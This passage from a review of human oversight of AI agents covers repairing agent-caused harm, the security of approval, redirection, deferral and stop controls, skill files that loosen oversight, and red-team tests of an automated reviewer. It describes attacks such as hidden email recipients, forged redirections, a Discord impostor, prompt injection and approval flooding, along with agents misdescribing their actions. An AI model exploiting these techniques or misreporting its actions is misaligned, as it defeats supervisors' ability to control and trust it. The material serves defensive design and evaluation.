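A larger group then rated pairs of plans on these qualities and picked the better plan in each pair, producing 1,130 judgments. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even if they were less thorough or did less to prevent problems in the long term. But informing people and respecting their choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, while speed mattered more in one about routing city traffic.

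Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in values, but the data can't rule out that the raters were hurried or confused.

If the difference is real, an agent shouldn't choose a repair by itself. One supervisor would apologize to all 200 recipients and ask them to delete the summary, and another would tell only the account manager, to avoid drawing attention to it. The agent could offer the supervisor a short menu of recovery plans, much as the agent in Feng and colleagues' example offers other report formats after a rejection.

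The researchers also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop in which an agent has already done some harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. Each situation appears twice, once with a 15-step limit for the repair and once with a 50-step limit.

In one task, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of a private one for accountants. A good repair meant deleting the message, checking that only the accounting team still had access to the file, posting it in the right channel and telling the people concerned what had happened.

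They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, in three arrangements. In the first, it simply started on the repair. In the other two, a language model first wrote ten possible plans and a second model chose one for the agent to carry out. The chooser was either a general model that had the list of eight qualities or a small model trained on the 1,130 judgments. Human evaluators then compared complete repairs:

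| Comparison | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Trained chooser over no planning | 67% |
| Chooser with the list over no planning | 61% |
| Trained chooser over chooser with the list | About 56%, from the paper's ratings |

The advantage over no planning was clearest with the 15-step limit, where the agent had little room for false starts. But some of the advantage may come from writing a plan at all, no matter who chooses it. A fourth arrangement, in which the agent carried out one of the ten plans at random, would have helped test this. The scores also record which repair people preferred, not how much of the harm it removed.

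In BackBench, Li and colleagues tell the agent that something has gone wrong, because they wanted to study repair separately from detection. Real supervisors don't get that help, and participants in the experiments on approval screens often didn't notice problems. Li and colleagues also caution that some harm is irreversible and that developers who can rely on recovery may put less effort into prevention.

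Repair also conflicts with the strongest kinds of stop, because an agent without a running process or a password can't withdraw a shared file or write to the people it emailed. Li and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving the repair to a separate routine. A supervisor could similarly cut off the original agent, keep its record, and start a new run with only the permissions the repair needs.

That might have worked for Yue. The comment in her agent's command referred to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so a new run allowed only to move messages from the trash to the inbox could have restored them. For the mailing list, the new run would need permission to write only to the 200 people who had received the summary. If it used the original list, it would also send its apology to 200 people who hadn't.

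## Security analyses of each intervention option

A new run with narrow permissions repairs damage safely only if the software enforces those permissions. Every other instruction a supervisor gives can also fail, for example if an attacker changes what the supervisor sees, sends an instruction in the supervisor's name, or makes an old permission cover a new action. Some of these failures can happen without an attacker, such as when an agent misdescribes its own work.

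| Option | What it trusts | What goes wrong if that trust fails | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The description matches the action | The supervisor approves one email and the harness sends another | Show the exact recipients and text, and run only that call |
| Redirect | The message came from the supervisor | Somebody else sets the agent's next goal | A separate channel that verifies who is writing |
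| Approve on conditions | The software matches rules to actions correctly | A permission for one contact covers other people | Narrow scope, a limit on uses and an expiry time |
| Defer | The right person answers, and silence is safe | A stranger approves, or the email goes out because nobody answered | A named approver, and no action without an answer |
| Take over | The agent has stopped, and the page is genuine | The agent undoes the supervisor's work, or a false page collects a password | Lock the agent out, and show the site's address outside the page |
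| Terminate | The person stopping the run has the right to | Somebody halts useful work | Let colleagues pause a run, but only the supervisor end it |

The takeover row is based only on reasoning. Some evidence supports the other rows, although much of it comes from simulations or from reports of individual flaws.

### Approval and the agent's description

If the agent writes the text on an approval screen, a supervisor can approve an action they never saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect the user even when an attacker controls the agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require something like the second condition. The code that a payer enters for a remote payment becomes invalid if the amount or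 payee changes from what the screen showed.

The researchers built a gateway that meets both conditions. It runs on a separate machine, converts each tool call into a standard record, and builds the approval screen from that record. The supervisor's phone then signs a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the record changes. After approval, the gateway runs the stored call, so the agent can't substitute another.

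In one test, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when a trusted screen showed the actual call. Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% with the description and 98% with the trusted screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had put placeholder text in the messages. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%.

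Kodathala and colleagues simulated several kinds of approver rather than testing people. When a simulated approver compared the screen with the task, attacks with a false description succeeded 54% of the time if the screen showed the agent's text and 3% of the time with the trusted screen. A simulated approver who always believed the agent's explanation did no better with the trusted screen, because it still included that explanation. Removing the explanation cut the attacks' success rate to 5%. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a milder remedy, putting the harness's own reason for requesting approval above the agent's words.

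In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a browser. Their software reads the recipient or amount from the form the agent is about to submit, and shows it outside the web page, where the page can't alter it. It also checks whether those details came from the user or from the page. Just before the action runs, the software compares it again with the approved one. Across 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68–100% of the time without this protection, depending on the model, and never with it. Agents still completed 78% of legitimate tasks.

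Those tests used a program in place of a person. Real supervisors would probably let some attacks through, since in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24% of harmful requests even with the best screen.

An accurate approval screen is also not enough if the action can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in eight approval mechanisms from widely used agent software. Three kept the approved action fixed, one did so partly, and four did not. In five mechanisms, an action could also run twice on one approval if somebody restored an earlier state of the run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a remedy in which the component that runs the action rechecks the approval and records its use, so a failure elsewhere can't make the approval reusable.

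None of this helps a supervisor who has stopped reading requests. Flooding a simulated approver with requests always succeeded eventually when there were no limits. Capping the number of pending requests and adding a lockout after repeated denials reduced the success rate only to 45–60%.

### Redirection and the sender's identity

The software should require stronger evidence of who sent a redirection than of who sent a "yes". An attacker who forges a redirection can tell the agent to do anything its tools allow, while one who forges a "yes" can release only a call that the agent has already proposed.

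The agent's own judgment isn't enough to determine what a user may do. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), language models sometimes accept a user's claim to a privileged identity without any evidence. This is harmless as long as the surrounding software doesn't base the user's permissions on the model's conclusion.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an impostor who used the display name of an agent's owner on the chat service Discord. The agent detected this in the original channel because it checked the account's user ID. In a new private channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicions, so it accepted the impostor as its owner, changed its own files and began preparing a shutdown. Storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix this, but the agent would still have to check it.

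Software outside the model can do the checking instead. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tests two such checks, one of which verifies a cryptographic signature on each message. Both blocked every unauthorized call across 150 trials for each combination of four models and three kinds of attack. Legitimate calls still went through at least 99.3% of the time.

A signature shows only who signed a message. If a supervisor pastes a client's email into an instruction, the signature will be valid for the whole text, including any prompt injection in the email. The interface should therefore keep quoted material separate from the supervisor's own words, and the harness should still check any tool call that follows.

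Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether approving on a separate device adds protection. They measured no difference from a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, because none of their tests let the attacker control that screen. Their tests therefore left out the reason for using a separate device, which is that an attacker who controls the computer could alter the screen and press the button.

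### Conditional approval and matching

A standing permission is risky because nobody reviews the later actions it covers. If a rule allows email to one contact, the harness has to correctly determine who the mail service will deliver each new email to. Mislabeled tools, which Yan found when testing consequence rules, are one source of error.

Two pieces of software can also read the same command differently. *ASTELD* (2026) found several recorded flaws in OpenClaw in which the command on the approval screen differed from what ran. *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes the fix for one flaw in OpenClaw's rule matching. The rule check and the program that runs the command now interpret it the same way, and OpenClaw refuses commands it can't interpret safely.

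Narrow limits reduce the damage when matching fails. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, a standing permission covers one tool in one session, has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses, and always restricts the recipient. By default, the gateway also requires fresh approval after five actions other than reading, or $200 of spending, within ten minutes, and no standing permission can override this. Without this requirement, a rule that allows "one recipient per email" would let an agent send 400 separate emails to a client's mailing list.

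The same study compared nearly identical designs with and without an "allow similar" option, the closest thing to a direct security test of an extra instruction. The attacker tried to use a permission granted for one recipient to reach a different one.

| Simulated approver | Attack success without "allow similar" | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main details but sometimes misses a change | 20% | 0% |
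| Approves without reading 30% of the time | 30% | 70% |

The option helped the attentive approver because the gateway, unlike the approver, never missed a changed recipient. It hurt the careless one because a single unread approval also covered later actions. If a share x of approvers are careless, the option breaks even when

0.2 × (1 − x) + 0.3 × x = 0.7 × x

which gives x = 1/3. The two rates of inattention are assumptions, so the exact threshold means little, but the direction is plausible. A supervisor who is too tired to read prompts is also the one most tempted to click "allow similar".

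### Deferral and what silence means

When a supervisor passes a decision to an account manager, the harness has to check that the answer comes from the account manager and that this person is allowed to approve the action. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473*, a record in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how one route in early versions of OpenClaw skipped the permission check, which let users decide approval requests without the right to do so.

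The harness also needs a safe response when the approver or the checking software doesn't answer. It can fail closed, which means refusing the action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification, requires this for deferred actions and limits how many can pile up. *Faramesh* (2026) handles late answers by having the software evaluate an action again under current conditions after a person approves it, rather than running it directly.

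Products don't always fail closed. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes one whose default lets an action run and records an alert when the decision service doesn't respond. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a default setup that asks for no approval and whose fallback setting is "full" instead of "deny". *The Last Human Gate* reports a plainer error, in which software that was completing a record silently filled in an approval. (*The Last Human Gate* (2026) is about automating governance decisions in organizations.)

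*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that a harness that refuses a request after a deadline is still answering for the supervisor. It suggests waiting and sending one reminder instead, although the work may then stall. Either way, the harness should report to the agent that nobody answered. If an agent asks to email a summary and the harness reports a refusal, the agent may conclude that the supervisor objected to the email and look for another way to send the summary.

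Failing closed lets anyone who can disable the approval service stop all the work that depends on it. A developer could limit the disruption by letting an agent keep reading files and writing drafts during an outage, while still blocking email and payments.

### Termination as a way to halt work

A stop button that bypasses the model protects the supervisor from an uncooperative agent, but the software also has to check that whoever presses it is authorized to do so.

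A strict identity check delays an emergency stop. If an agent is sending two emails a second, a 20-second login lets it email 40 more people. One compromise is to let any colleague pause the agent immediately, but require a login to resume or end the run. A malicious pause then wastes time but loses no saved work. This suggestion is based on the consequences of delay and misuse, since none of these studies measured how often people misuse a stop control.

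Stopping an agent should also cancel every open approval request. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, an answer that arrives after a stop has no effect, so clicking an old "allow" button can't restart part of the work.

### AIRGuard's limit on risk estimates

Automated reviewers estimate how dangerous an action is, but a low-risk action may still be unauthorized. In *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a risk estimate can make the system's response stricter, but it can never grant permission that the user or a trusted policy didn't give.

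Each permission in AIRGuard records who granted it, which agent or session it applies to, which targets and actions it covers, when it expires, and what to do about anything it doesn't cover. Web pages and documents can't grant permissions. The permission for a single step can be narrower than the permission for the whole task, but not broader.

Suppose a supervisor has allowed an agent to email a summary to one contact, and the agent reads a document with an instruction to send all summaries to an "audit" address as well. AIRGuard won't simply send the email, because the permission doesn't cover that address, even if it looks harmless. If the agent instead writes to the right contact but attaches salary records, AIRGuard can inspect or block the email based on its risk estimate, even though the recipient is allowed.

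A simple way to follow this rule is to choose the stricter of two responses:

strictness = max(strictness required by permission, strictness required by risk)

If the software averaged the two instead, a very low risk score could make up for missing permission.

AIRGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5% on AgentTrap, a set of tests with untrustworthy helper files. It also lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed from 88% to 84%. On DTAP-150, which covers areas such as finance and law, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18% to 6%, but lowered task completion from 94% to 76%.

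Qin and colleagues examined the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against two OpenAI models despite AIRGuard. In 11 of them, AIRGuard didn't recognize the decisive action as dangerous. The rule also can't help if the software misreads the original permission.

Another test compared enforcing the rules with merely telling the model about them, using GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
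|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Rules in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Rules enforced by software | 4% | 75% |

Writing the rules into the prompt cost nothing in completed tasks, but it prevented far fewer attacks.

### Skill files that tell agents not to ask

Many instructions that shape oversight exist only as text. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches its description. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analyzed 1.53 million distinct English skills from public code repositories. They looked for instructions that loosen human oversight, such as "proceed without asking", and others that tighten it, such as "wait for approval before deploying".

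| | Loosens oversight | Tightens oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with at least one such instruction | 5.8%, about 88,000 | 16.9%, about 258,000 |
| Share of distinct lines containing an oversight phrase | 13.3% | 36.4% |

Tightening is therefore much more common, but 70% of the loosening instructions don't state any limits, such as applying only to automated tests. The largest group, at 34%, tells the agent to use settings that skip prompts or checks. Another 27% tell it not to ask for confirmation, and 16% tell it not to stop.

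Most of these lines seem to be there for convenience, but they are more common where mistakes can do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of oversight language, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights have 1.7–1.8 times the odds of loosening oversight, and they don't tighten it more to compensate.

Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the harness enforces from those that exist only as instructions. They don't count how many there are of each, and the same checkpoint can be enforced in one product and not in another. A skill containing "don't ask" can cancel an instruction to ask before sending email, but it can't release an email that the harness holds until someone approves it. Requests to report each change or to stop and ask when blocked will often exist only as instructions, because they don't correspond to a single tool call that the harness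 can hold. Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting email also existed only as text.

The study examined the text of skills but did not test whether agents follow it. Its totals are uncertain because a program classified most of the lines. On a test set, the program found 61% of the loosening instructions, and 70% of its flags were correct. The initial phrase search probably missed many others, so the true number may be higher.

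Existing security scanners offer limited help. The better of two scanners found 46% of the instructions that loosen oversight, but most of its flags were wrong, and about a quarter fell on instructions that *tighten* oversight. The language model behind the scanners did better when the researchers asked it directly about human control. It found 61% of the loosening instructions, and 71% of its flags were correct. Half of the loosening text, counting copies, comes from 960 distinct lines, which is few enough for people to review by hand.

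### Red-team tests of automated review

Automated review adds another component that an attacker can try to fool. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test Claude Code's reviewer for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

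Apollo then retested the reviewer on both the shared attacks and attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it fell to about 8%, so the reviewer did not improve only by learning the shared examples.

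The 7% measures how often the reviewer missed attacks that Apollo designed to find its weak points, not how often it errs in ordinary use. Anthropic considers these attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, but ordinary mistakes can be harder to spot because they look like part of the task. The 7% can't be compared with the 11% and 17% that the reviewer missed in Anthropic's other tests, because those tests used different actions and possibly different versions of the reviewer. It also doesn't measure how often the reviewer blocks harmless work.

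Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. Without the review, 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer attacks on its own. Its attack success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with the review mode in OpenAI's Codex.

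### Exposure beyond binary approval

Conditional approval probably adds the most exposure, because one mistake can authorize many later actions that nobody sees. The simulation with careless approvers and the recorded flaws in rule matching both support this, but no experiment has measured this exposure with real supervisors under attack.

Redirection adds the next most risk. The Discord case shows that an agent can accept instructions from an impostor, and signed messages stopped unauthorized calls in tests. Ranking redirection above deferral is a judgment based on what a forged message could do. Deferral adds another identity to verify and a longer wait, but a deferred request still concerns one known action. Takeover exposes the supervisor directly to manipulative web pages, and its ranking also rests on reasoning. Termination adds the least risk, since most systems with binary approval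 already have a stop button and the usual harm from misusing it is lost time.

This ranking assumes that supervisors would otherwise review each action. Many Claude Code users skip the prompts. For them, a permission limited to one recipient and one day would reduce exposure, even if the software sometimes misapplied it.
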